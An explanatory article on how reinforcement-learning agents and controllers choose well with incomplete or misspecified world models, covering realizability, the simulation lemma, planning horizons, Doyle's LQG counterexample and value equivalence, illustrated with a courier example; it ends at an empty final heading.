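# Robust agent design under approximate environment models

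## Why an agent's model of the world is never complete

Robust agent design under approximate environment models is the study of how an agent can choose well when its description of the world is incomplete or wrong. Control engineers, economists, statisticians and AI researchers work on the problem. The terms below come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to act.

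An *agent* chooses actions, and its *environment* responds with observations and rewards, which are numbers that measure how well the agent is doing. The *history* is the record of actions and observations so far, and a *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every history. A *model* is the agent's description of how the environment responds to actions. Some agents store a model explicitly, as a map or a simulator, while others have one that is only implied by their behaviour. No one expects a model to include every detail. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the example of weather forecasting, which uses a mathematical model of the atmosphere that keeps the properties that matter for the forecast and drops the rest.

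The standard simple environment is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. When the agent sees only part of the state, the process is partially observable, and the history matters because old observations carry information about the hidden part. Zhu points out that the history can also help an agent that sees the whole state but does not yet know the transition probabilities.

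A courier has to cross a river every morning. Taking the bridge gives a reward of 10 if it is open and −20 if it is closed, while the road around always gives 4. The courier's model puts the probability of closure at 0.1, so the bridge's expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and the courier takes it. For a closure probability p, the bridge's expected reward is 10 − 30p, which falls below the road's 4 when p exceeds 0.2.

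*Regret* is the reward lost compared with a stated benchmark, usually the best policy for the true environment. If the true closure probability is 0.3, the bridge is worth 1. A courier who keeps taking it averages 3 less reward per trip than one who takes the road, or 300 less over a hundred trips.

### Realizability and why it fails

A courier who does not know the closure probability can try to learn it. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses, each a full description of how the environment might behave, and gives each a prior probability. As observations come in, the agent shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted them well. The usual guarantees for this procedure assume *realizability*, which means that the prior gives the true environment a nonzero probability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) highlight this assumption in *Embedded Agency*. *Misspecification* is the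 failure of realizability, in which case every hypothesis the agent considers is false in some respect.

Suppose the courier considers every fixed closure probability and treats the days as independent, but the bridge closes for maintenance every tenth day. The courier's estimate settles at 0.1, which is the right frequency, but the courier never learns the schedule, however much data comes in, because none of the hypotheses includes one. The courier takes the bridge every day and averages 7. Someone who knew the schedule would take the road every tenth day and average 9.4.

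Bayesian learning keeps one guarantee without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant describe the hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts in proportion to their probability. If predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the agent's total score over any sequence of observations falls below a given expert's by at most the logarithm of one over that expert's prior probability. For an expert with a prior of one in a thousand, the gap is at most about 10 bits, however long the sequence runs. But this bound is relative to the agent's own experts, all of whom may be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever or fail to match the observed frequencies, and that the agent may misidentify what causes what. The bound also covers only predictions, and Demski and Garrabrant know of no similar result for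 actions that doesn't assume realizability.

The courier's problem could probably be fixed by adding schedules to the list of hypotheses, but the general problem is harder, partly because an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and cannot hold even one fully detailed description of it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. The environment is an unbounded computation that follows the same local rule everywhere, like the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite machine running inside one region of it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent faces a partially observable process with infinitely many states, so a bigger agent would still be too small. They also argue that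 the agent should never stop learning, though this conclusion depends on the goal they give it, which rewards continual adaptation. An agent with a narrow task might do well with a fixed policy.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that being smaller than the world does not by itself quite prove that an agent's model must be incomplete. A small agent might hold the exact laws of physics and the starting conditions in compact form, and so in a sense have the true hypothesis. But it would still be unable to work out most of what the laws imply. A Bayesian learner needs each hypothesis to yield probabilities for the next observation, so it cannot update its belief in a hypothesis whose predictions it cannot compute.

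A second obstacle is that the world contains the agent. A complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the agent. On the podcast AXRP, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent is, and none can contain a complete model of the agent. A Bayesian agent, Kosoy argued, is therefore falsely certain that the world has low computational complexity. The idealised agent AIXI avoids this restriction by considering every computable environment, but it can do so only because it is not itself computable and is more powerful than any of those environments.

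Self-reference can also make a correct model impossible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a cartographer who maps the final route of an unfinished road, but the construction crew reads the map and deliberately builds a different route, so adding detail would not make the map correct.

### Other agents and the grain of truth

In games, each player tries to predict others who are trying to predict that player. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat the same game indefinitely, each starting with beliefs about the others' strategies. If every player's prior gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict the course of play and end up in a Nash equilibrium, where each strategy is a best reply to the others. Game theorists call this realizability condition the *grain of truth*.

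Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show how hard it can be to get a complete model of a world that contains other agents. Two players, A and B, each turn a penny face up or face down every day. A wins a prize if the pennies match, B wins one if they do not, and neither knows how much the other values the prizes. If A expects B to play tails, A plays tails too. But if B predicts well, B foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them intends to randomise, and a strictly rational player randomises only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to that player, given the player's prediction. For example, if B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127, B randomises only if B's private valuations make the two choices equal at exactly that probability. Foster and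 Young draw the valuations at random from a continuous range, so the chance of such a balance is zero, and in every round at least one player predicts badly. This simple version assumes that players look only one round ahead, but the theorem also covers far-sighted players. In the games it describes, some player never learns to predict, whatever the players' prior beliefs.

Giving an agent more hypotheses about its opponent often fails to complete its model, because the best policy against the larger set may lie outside that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players gain from cooperating but each is tempted to defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a fixed date, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best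 policy against an opponent using one of these strategies is also in the set, so each player has a grain of truth, meaning that its hypotheses include the other's actual strategy. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best policy falls outside it. An optimal policy is usually more sophisticated than any strategy the player has considered, so an equally sophisticated opponent will not have considered it either.

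The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates it as finding a large class of environments, some of which contain other Bayesian agents whose priors range over that same class. Direct simulation fails because a program that runs its opponent, which in turn runs the program, never finishes. Leike and colleagues instead use a *reflective oracle*, which programs can query to learn whether a given program, possibly one that uses the oracle itself, will output 1 with more than a given probability. A program could therefore query which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other, which would make any fixed answer false. The oracle avoids this by giving each answer half the time, which makes the two outputs equally likely. With this oracle, Leike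 and colleagues construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the relevant best responses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction and repairs a gap in the earlier work's treatment of Kalai and Lehrer's original question.

Wyeth and colleagues say the problem is solved, but Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, credit the reflective-oracle results as progress and still call it open. The disagreement seems to be about what should count as a solution. The oracle is only limit-computable, which means a program can produce answers that converge on the right ones, but there is no way to tell how close they are at any moment. Agents built on it also need unlimited processing power, as Demski and Garrabrant note. The construction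 shows that mutual prediction is not contradictory, but it does not supply a grain of truth to an agent that has to decide in limited time. Leike and colleagues add that even with a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent may never learn to act well in an environment where one wrong move does permanent damage, since it will avoid the experiments that would correct its prior.

### What an incomplete model can still get right

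An incomplete model can still be useful. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider an endless sequence of zeros and ones in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. No model can be expected to predict the odd-numbered bits, but they proved that a suitably normalised universal prediction method eventually predicts the even-numbered ones correctly. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) added bounds on its errors in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. Handwriting recognition has the same structure. There may be a fairly simple rule for matching the image of a character to the right letter, but no simple rule for predicting which image comes next.

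A model *captures* a regularity if its predictions agree with the regularity wherever the regularity fixes something. Elsewhere it may predict anything, or nothing. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) calls a model incomplete if it specifies some features of the process behind the data and leaves others unresolved, so that a family of probability distributions is compatible with it. A single distribution over the sequence, by contrast, must assign a probability to every bit, including those the regularity doesn't fix. An agent that assigns those bits probability 1/2 will accept a bet on one of them at slightly better than even odds, even from someone who has already seen the bit.

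Incomplete models weaken the realizability requirement. The truth only has to satisfy one of the agent's hypotheses, which need not describe it in full detail. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents each such hypothesis as a convex set of probability distributions, and places this setting between the realizable case and the case where the truth may be anything.

Whether a regularity captured by the model is useful depends on when the agent has to choose. Suppose a signal lamp on the courier's side of the river is red exactly when the bridge is closed, but the courier doesn't know how often it turns red. A courier who sees the lamp before setting out doesn't need probabilities and can take the bridge on green, which yields 10, or the road on red, which yields 4. A courier who must commit to a route before seeing the lamp can't use the rule and still has to work out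 whether the closure probability is above or below 0.2.

### Small errors, missing rules and missing variables

When a model does make predictions, they can be wrong in different ways. The agent-foundations entry *World model* suggests that a definition of a model should include a measure of its error, which might be a single number, or only a partial ordering if some kinds of error can't be ranked against each other. The courier example shows why one number may not be enough, since the model's closure probability can stay at 0.1 while the truth varies.

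In one town, a bridge closes with probability 0.12 each day. The agent's model of the town is slightly wrong everywhere. It assigns the bridge a value of 7 when the true value is 6.4, but the bridge is still the right choice.

In another town, the courier's estimate of a 0.1 probability that the bridge is closed is exactly right except on the day of the annual fair, when the bridge is always closed. The courier's model includes the calendar but has no rule for the fair, so the courier takes the bridge that day and receives a reward of −20 instead of the 4 it would have received by taking the road.

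In the town with the maintenance schedule, whether the bridge is open depends on the number of days since the last closure, but the courier's model is missing this variable. The bridge can therefore be open on one day and closed on another that looks identical in the model, and the courier attributes the difference to chance.

| What is wrong with the model | Error in the yearly closure rate | Average error in the daily probability | Reward lost per trip |
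|---|---|---|---|
| A small error every day | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| No rule for the fair | about 0.0025 | about 0.0025 | about 0.07 |
| No variable for the schedule | 0 | 0.18 | 2.4 |

The model that loses the most reward matches the yearly closure rate exactly. The model that misses the fair is about eight times as accurate on the daily probabilities as the model with small errors everywhere, but of the two, it is the one that sends the courier to a closed bridge.

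The errors also differ in how experience corrects them. With more mornings at the bridge, a courier's estimate of 0.1 will move towards 0.12. The courier learns nothing about the fair until it comes round, and not even then if they happen to take the road that day for some other reason. Closures in the records are exactly ten days apart, but a courier who only re-weights fixed closure probabilities will never detect the schedule, so someone has to notice the pattern and add the variable.

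## How errors in the model turn into lost reward

Each of the courier's trips is separate, so a bad choice one morning has no effect on the next. In most environments actions have lasting consequences, so the agent has to predict many steps ahead, and small errors at each step can add up. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved a limit on the total error, now called the *simulation lemma*, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*.

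The usual setting is an MDP with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies a reward by γ for every step it waits, so a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts as γ¹⁰. The *value* of a policy in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is also called the *effective horizon* because it is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks.

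The model's error for a state and action is the *L1 distance* between the true and modelled probabilities, which is the sum of their absolute differences over all possible next states. A model that puts the probability of a closed bridge at 0.10 when it is really 0.12 has an L1 error of 0.04, because it is 0.02 too low on "closed" and 0.02 too high on "open". The lemma assumes that this error is at most ε for every state and action.

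### The simulation lemma

Lobel and Parr (2024) include a short proof in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Take a single policy, and let V(s) be its true value in state s and V̂(s) its value according to the model. Each is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. If the model has the rewards right, they cancel in the difference:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

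Here P(s′) and P̂(s′) are the true and modelled probabilities that s′ comes next. The sum containing P − P̂ is the error from this one step. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from V leaves this sum unchanged. V lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so subtracting the midpoint of that range leaves values of at most 1/(2(1−γ)) in absolute value. This step therefore contributes at most γε/(2(1−γ)).

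The other sum is an average of the misjudgements in the states that might come next. If D is the largest misjudgement in any state, this sum contributes at most γD. So D ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives

D ≤ γε / (2(1−γ)²).

The effective horizon appears twice because the model can misplace probability at every step, and each misplacement can affect all future reward. Errors in the rewards matter less. If each reward in the model is off by at most ε, these errors add at most ε/(1−γ), which has only one factor of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast.

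The model's estimate of any one policy's value is off by at most D. An agent that plans with the model chooses the policy with the highest estimated value. At worst, the model undervalues the truly best policy by D and overvalues the chosen one by D. Because the chosen policy's estimated value is at least as high as the best policy's, its true value is at most 2D = γε/(1−γ)² lower.

For ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9, but 99 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. At the longer horizon, the bound guarantees almost nothing for a model that misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step.

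The bound is too pessimistic at long horizons, as Lobel and Parr point out. The proof charges for a fresh ε of error at every step, and over a long enough horizon this adds up to more than all the probability there is. They track instead how much of the true and the modelled distributions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ, which leads to a smaller limit on D:

D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

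Doubling this gives a loss bound of 0.86 at γ = 0.9 and 66 at γ = 0.99. That is an improvement, but 66 out of 100 is still a large loss. Lobel and Parr also prove that their limit on D is the best possible, using an example in which one state gives a reward of 1 forever and the model wrongly includes a small chance of moving to a state that gives no reward.

A version of their example shows how the error can reduce reward. A courier with γ = 0.99 has to choose between two contracts. The first pays 1 a day and is permanent, but the courier's model gives it a 0.5% chance each day of ending for good. The second pays 0.67 a day and actually has a 0.5% chance each day of ending for good, but is permanent in the model. Both errors have an L1 size of 0.01. In the model the contracts are worth 66.9 and 67.0, so the courier chooses the second. Their true values are 100 and 44.8, so the courier loses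 about 55.

### Why a shorter planning horizon can help

The same courier would choose correctly if it looked less far ahead. With γ = 0.98, the permanent contract is worth 40.2 in the model and the other is worth 33.5, so the courier takes the permanent one. The model's errors concern slow risks, which matter less to a courier who gives less weight to the distant future.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) study this effect in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They separate the discount factor used to measure the agent's success, γ_eval, from the one the agent plans with, γ. An agent that plans with a smaller γ neglects later rewards, and the reward it loses this way is at most the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ). In return, errors in the model add up over fewer steps.

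For γ_eval = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, adding the loss from neglecting later rewards to the simulation lemma's bound gives a total that is lowest at γ ≈ 0.98. There, neglecting later rewards loses at most 49.5 and the model's errors lose at most 25, for a total of 74.5, compared with 99 at γ = 0.99. But this improvement depends on the loose version of the lemma. With Lobel and Parr's tighter bound, the best planning horizon lowers the total only from 66.2 to 65.3. If the model's error is five times as large, the tighter bound also favours a much shorter horizon.

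Jiang and colleagues give another reason for the effect, which applies when the agent estimates its model from limited data. They count the policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so there is exactly one such policy, barring ties. As γ grows, the set gains policies and loses none. If a policy is optimal at some γ, adding a suitable chance of staying put at each step makes it optimal at a larger γ too, because the slower transitions offset the agent's greater patience. With 10 states and 2 actions, the set eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

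Choosing a policy using a model learned from data carries a risk similar to overfitting in statistics. The more policies are considered, the more likely it is that one looks best only because of chance patterns in the data. Jiang and colleagues prove a loss bound whose model-error term grows with the number of policies considered and shrinks with the amount of data.

They tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions each, estimating models from between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. They measured success at γ_eval = 0.99, but for every amount of data the best planning discount was, on average, well below that. It rose as the data increased. They found a similar pattern in a planning program that simulates possible futures in a game-like task. With few simulations, a medium search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number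 of simulations.

Random MDPs probably favour short horizons, since an action's effects there tend to fade after a few steps. Suppose the courier must choose between a permanent contract that pays 0.3 a day and one that pays nothing for 100 days and 1 a day after that. At γ = 0.99 the delayed contract is worth 36.6 and the other 30, but a courier who plans with γ = 0.98 values them at 6.6 and 15 and turns the delayed one down. The right planning horizon therefore depends on the task as well as on the model. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, holding back part of the data and checking which horizon does best on it. In their random MDPs, this did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon at each amount of data.

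### Values that are only nearly linear

Many agents face too many states and actions to list. They describe each action, or each pair of state and action, by d numbers called *features*, and estimate value as a weighted sum of them. If the true values were exactly linear in the features, the agent would have only d weights to learn. In practice the true values are at best nearly linear, so some error ε remains whatever the weights.

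Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) asked in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* whether a nearly linear value function is enough for an agent to learn from few samples, and found that it often isn't. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) simplified the argument in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*. They start with a *bandit*, a problem in which the agent chooses among actions and sees a reward, with no states to track.

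A space with many dimensions contains exponentially many directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. Suppose each action has one of these directions as its features, and one action gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. If the good action's features are used as the weights, the weighted sum is 1 for that action and close to 0 for every other, so the rewards are nearly linear in the features. This is true whichever action is the good one, so an agent that tries an action and receives 0 rules out only that action. With k actions, it needs about k/2 tries on average to find the good one.

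With 1,000 features, an agent may need about 18 trillion tries to be sure of getting within 2ε of the best action. Lattimore and colleagues prove that about 7,750 well-chosen tries are always enough if the agent accepts a loss of up to about 91ε. In general, the loss an agent has to accept to avoid needing so many tries grows with ε√d, where d is the number of features.

The √d comes from how the agent extrapolates. It tests a small set of actions spread out in feature space, fits the weights by least squares, and predicts the rewards of all the others. Each prediction is a weighted combination of the test results. Every test result may be off by ε, and in the worst case these errors all push a prediction the same way. A good choice of tests keeps the combined effect below ε√(2d), but for some sets of features, no set of tests small enough to be practical does much better.

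Ordinary supervised learning avoids this problem because it judges a predictor by its average error on cases like those in the training data. Lattimore and colleagues note that the part of the average squared error caused by imperfect features stays around ε², with no factor of d. An agent, however, picks the action with the highest predicted reward, which may be one of the few where the prediction is badly wrong.

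Longer tasks make this worse. Du and colleagues consider tasks with H steps, in which a sequence of choices leads to one of exponentially many end points. They prove that an agent may need a number of attempts exponential in H, even if the values of all policies are linear up to an error of order √(H/d). This holds even if the agent knows where each action leads and doesn't know only the rewards. They attribute the difficulty to the agent not knowing which states its predictions need to be accurate in. When the optimal values are exactly linear and the environment is deterministic, a polynomial number of attempts is enough, so a small departure from linearity can raise the number needed from polynomial to exponential.

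If the agent can start a simulator from any state, Lattimore and colleagues guarantee a loss of at most order ε√d/(1−γ)². One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from repeatedly estimating and improving the policy. The other comes from acting greedily on values that are slightly wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives Singh and Yee's older bound for this greedy step. If the estimated values are wrong by at most ε, a greedy policy loses at most 2γε/(1−γ), or 198ε at γ = 0.99.

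These are worst-case results, and the amplification can be smaller under some conditions. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) studies *kernel* methods, which measure how similar two inputs are and in effect use infinitely many features. It shows that for a large class of kernels the amplification grows only logarithmically, or as a power of a logarithm, instead of as a square root. The idea is to keep errors local. An agent that learns as it acts does this by dividing the input space into regions and fitting a separate estimate in each, so that an error in one region can't distort predictions in another. Under the paper's conditions, the extra regret is then about ε per round, up to logarithmic factors. For data collected in advance, the conditions hold for periodic versions of several popular kernels but not automatically for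 the standard versions.

*Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) shows that beyond a certain level of misspecification, a linear model does not help an agent find good actions, and the agent might as well test each one separately. Below that level, an agent that knows a limit on the error in advance can allow for it by widening its confidence intervals. More experience does not remove the loss caused by misspecification. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) derives a regret bound with a term that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and notes that such a term is unavoidable in general.

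### Models that fail only in some places

The simulation lemma and most of the results on features assume that the model is good everywhere. Appel and Kosoy (2025) object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that realistic approximations often work well in some regions and break down outside them.

For example, the courier's model that lacks a rule for the annual fair gives closure a probability of 0.1 on the day of the fair, when the true probability is 1. This is an L1 error of 1.8. The lemma uses the error in the worst state, so ε is 1.8 for the whole model. With γ = 0.9 and rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss bound is 162, although the largest possible loss is 10. The average loss is small because the fair happens only once a year.

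An exact version of the lemma avoids part of this problem. Jamieson, in a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, gives it as

Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V.

Here Q and Q̂ are the true and modelled values of taking an action and then following the policy, and P and P̂ are now tables of transition probabilities. The factor (P − P̂)V is the one-step error for each state and action, and the inverse matrix sums these errors, weighted by how often and how soon the policy encounters them in the model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) does the same sum along the path the policy takes in the real environment. In either form, an error in a state the policy rarely reaches adds little to the total.

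But this is reassuring only for a policy whose path the agent already knows. A planning agent compares many policies, some of which lead to places where it has little data, and it may prefer one of them because the model is wrong there. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a second simulation lemma with a separate term for this, so the misjudgement depends on both the model's error on the data and how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

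In their original paper, Kearns and Singh deal with regional errors by having the agent model only the states it has visited often enough to estimate well, which they call *known* states. The model merges all other states into a single dead end with no reward. They prove that either some policy that stays among the known states is nearly as good as the best policy overall, or some policy has a substantial chance of reaching an unknown state within a limited number of steps. The agent can tell which is true by planning in its partial model, and it then either collects the reward or explores. Exploration ends because there are finitely many states and each needs only a limited number of visits to become known. The agent may never have to model all of them, if it can do nearly as well as possible without the rest.

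The guarantee covers errors due to lack of data, in environments where the agent can see the full state and there are few enough states to visit each one many times. The number of visits required per state grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so the guarantee is more useful as a proof of principle than as a practical method. It also does not cover misspecification, such as the courier's missing variable for the maintenance schedule. Appel and Kosoy propose letting a model allow a set of probability distributions where it cannot be precise.

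### Doyle's counterexample

The simulation lemma can bound the lost reward because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later rewards are discounted. In control engineering, costs often have no upper limit, and a tiny error in the model can make a good controller fail completely.

In *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control, a standard problem in the field, the system's state changes according to linear equations with random disturbances, and the controller receives only noisy measurements. The goal is to minimize the square of the deviations plus the square of the control effort. The optimal controller uses a filter to estimate the current state from the measurements and a feedback rule to set the control in proportion to that estimate. When the state can be measured directly, the optimal controller needs no filter and provably tolerates large errors. Its *gain margin*, which is how far the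 real effect of the control can differ from the modelled effect before the system becomes unstable, is at least 6 decibels, or about a factor of two. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed once the filter is included.

The proof is a single example with two state variables, x₁ and x₂. Without control, both move away from zero at an increasing rate. The controller measures only x₁ and acts on x₂, which in turn affects x₁. The designer chooses q, the weight on deviations relative to control effort, and σ, the strength of the random disturbances relative to the measurement noise. The optimal feedback rule then has strength f = 2 + √(4+q), and the optimal filter corrects its estimate with strength d = 2 + √(4+σ).

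Now suppose that the control's real effect is m times what the model assumes. If the model is right, m = 1. To find out whether the combined system is stable, Doyle examines its characteristic polynomial, whose roots are the rates at which disturbances grow or die out. The system is stable only if every root has a negative real part, and this requires all the coefficients to be positive. Two of them depend on m:

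- the constant term, 1 + (1 − m)df
- the coefficient of the linear term, d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

The constant term is negative when m is greater than 1 + 1/(df). The polynomial is then negative at zero but positive for large numbers, so it has a positive root, and some disturbance grows without limit. When m is less than 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df), the linear coefficient is negative and the system is also unstable.

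With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10, and the controller fails if the control is just over 1% stronger than the model assumes, or 8% weaker. With q = σ = 9,600, both are 100, and the controller fails if the control is just over 0.01% stronger. As q and σ increase, the margins on both sides shrink towards zero. Each of these controllers is optimal if m = 1.

A large q makes the controller react strongly to any deviation, and a large σ makes the filter react strongly to each measurement. The filter also uses the model to predict the control's effect. When that prediction is slightly wrong, the filter misestimates the state and the controller responds forcefully to the mistake. Doyle remarks that engineers had often raised q and σ in the hope of making their controllers less sensitive.

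This particular system is fragile at any setting, not only at the extreme ones in the example, because f and d are always above 4, which keeps the upper margin below 1/16, or about 6%. Other systems may have comfortable margins, but Doyle's result shows that optimality for the model does not guarantee them, so designers have to check each controller separately. As a possible remedy, Doyle suggests designing the filter as if the system had more noise than it does, which gives up some accuracy under the model in exchange for a larger margin.

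## Which parts of a model the agent's choices depend on

To choose between the bridge and the road, the courier only needs to know whether the closure probability is below 0.2. If the true probability is 0.12, an estimate of 0.01 or 0.19 leads to the same choice.

The courier needs a more accurate estimate when there are more options. Suppose a neighbour sometimes offers the courier a lift by another route, which gives a reward of 6.7. The bridge is better than the lift only if the closure probability is below 0.11. A courier who estimates 0.10 when the truth is 0.12 takes the bridge, which is worth 6.4, and gets 0.3 less than the lift would have given. Each new option adds a cutoff, and a courier who might be offered any reward would need the exact probability.

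### Value equivalence

Grimm and others generalise this idea to MDPs. Many planning methods repeat a single calculation, the *Bellman update*. It takes a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, and computes a new number for each state s:

T_π v(s) = expected immediate reward + γ × expected v(next state)

If v is a guess at the policy's value, the update improves it, and repeated updates converge on the true value. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if both give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that uses only those policies and functions will plan the same way with either model.

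A value-equivalent model can have badly wrong transition probabilities without causing any loss. Suppose the courier starts each trip at home and can take the road or a ferry. The road gives a reward of 4 and leads back home. The ferry gives no reward and lands at the east quay with probability 0.9 and the west quay with probability 0.1. At either quay the courier makes a delivery worth 12 and returns home. The courier's model swaps the two landing probabilities, an L1 error of 1.6 out of a possible 2. The simulation lemma gives no useful guarantee for an error this large, but the actual loss is zero because the two quays have the same value under every policy. With γ = 0.9, always taking the ferry is worth 56.8 and always taking the road is worth 40, both in the model and in reality.

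The model passes if and only if every function in the set gives the two quays the same number. In general, adding policies and functions shrinks the set of adequate models. With 10 states and 2 actions, a transition table has 20 rows of 10 probabilities. Each row sums to 1, so it has 9 free numbers, and the whole table has 180. If the policies cover both actions in every state, each function imposes one equation on every row. Each function that isn't a weighted sum of the earlier ones and a constant therefore removes 20 free numbers, so nine such functions leave only the true table.

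*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement. The model has to give each policy in the set the right value, but single updates of other functions may be wrong. Many models can meet this condition even when the set contains every policy, because they can be wrong about irrelevant details, such as the background of an image. Any policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the environment. For this guarantee, the model only needs to give the right values for *deterministic* policies, which never randomise.

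The guarantee can fail if the set leaves out even one deterministic policy, since that policy may be the only optimal one. The courier's model without the maintenance schedule has this problem. It gives the right average reward for always taking the bridge (7) and for always taking the road (4). But for the best policy, which takes the road on maintenance days and the bridge on all other days, it predicts an average of 6.7 when the true average is 9.4.

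### How well prediction scores track control

Developers usually train a model to predict what happens next and then plan with it. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this training improves the model's predictions, while the agent's goal is to earn reward. They compared each model's *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability it gives to what actually happens next, with the reward the agent earned when planning with that model. They used 1,000 models of cart-pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Agents tended to earn more with models that had higher log-likelihood on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend on data that covered the whole range of states and actions.

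They also took one cart-pole model and searched for small changes that would lower its reward without lowering its log-likelihood. By changing only the last layer, about 1% of the network's parameters, they cut the reward from 176 to 98 while the log-likelihood rose slightly. A model with a high log-likelihood can therefore still lead to poor control, though the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

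Recent work finds the same mismatch in *latent* world models, which predict a compressed description of the next observation instead of the observation itself. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of one such model and finds that the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst at long-horizon planning. The versions also differed in how much history they received, so their accuracy may not explain the difference in planning. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) takes a recorded action and its outcome, and searches for a nearby action whose predicted outcome is closer to the recorded one. When carried out, the new action could end farther from the recorded outcome than the original action.

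A model's total prediction error can be a poor guide to whether the agent succeeds, partly because it mixes important variables with unimportant ones. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested an agent that has to remember which goal is active, and added noise to the model's prediction of that variable. The agent succeeded in 197 of 240 episodes, walked into a hazard in 35 and ran out of time in 8. The total prediction error did not reflect these differences. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) emphasises that the error is also averaged over the training data, while success depends on the states the planner visits.

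The mismatch also appears in models that generate video of what a robot would see. *WorldArena* (2026) scores such models on 16 measures of video quality and on three practical uses, including planning a robot's actions. According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models rank differently on appearance than on usefulness. Yu and colleagues argue that a model's accuracy has meaning only relative to a stated use, and they accept measures of video quality when the purpose is to make videos.

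Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, found that training on longer predictions made long-range forecasts substantially more accurate in tests on 18 simulated systems and data from an unstable robot. But the improvement may be in parts of the forecast that don't affect the agent's choices. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to errors near an expert's path, which helped when data was scarce but requires knowing a good path in advance.

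### Training a model to get values right

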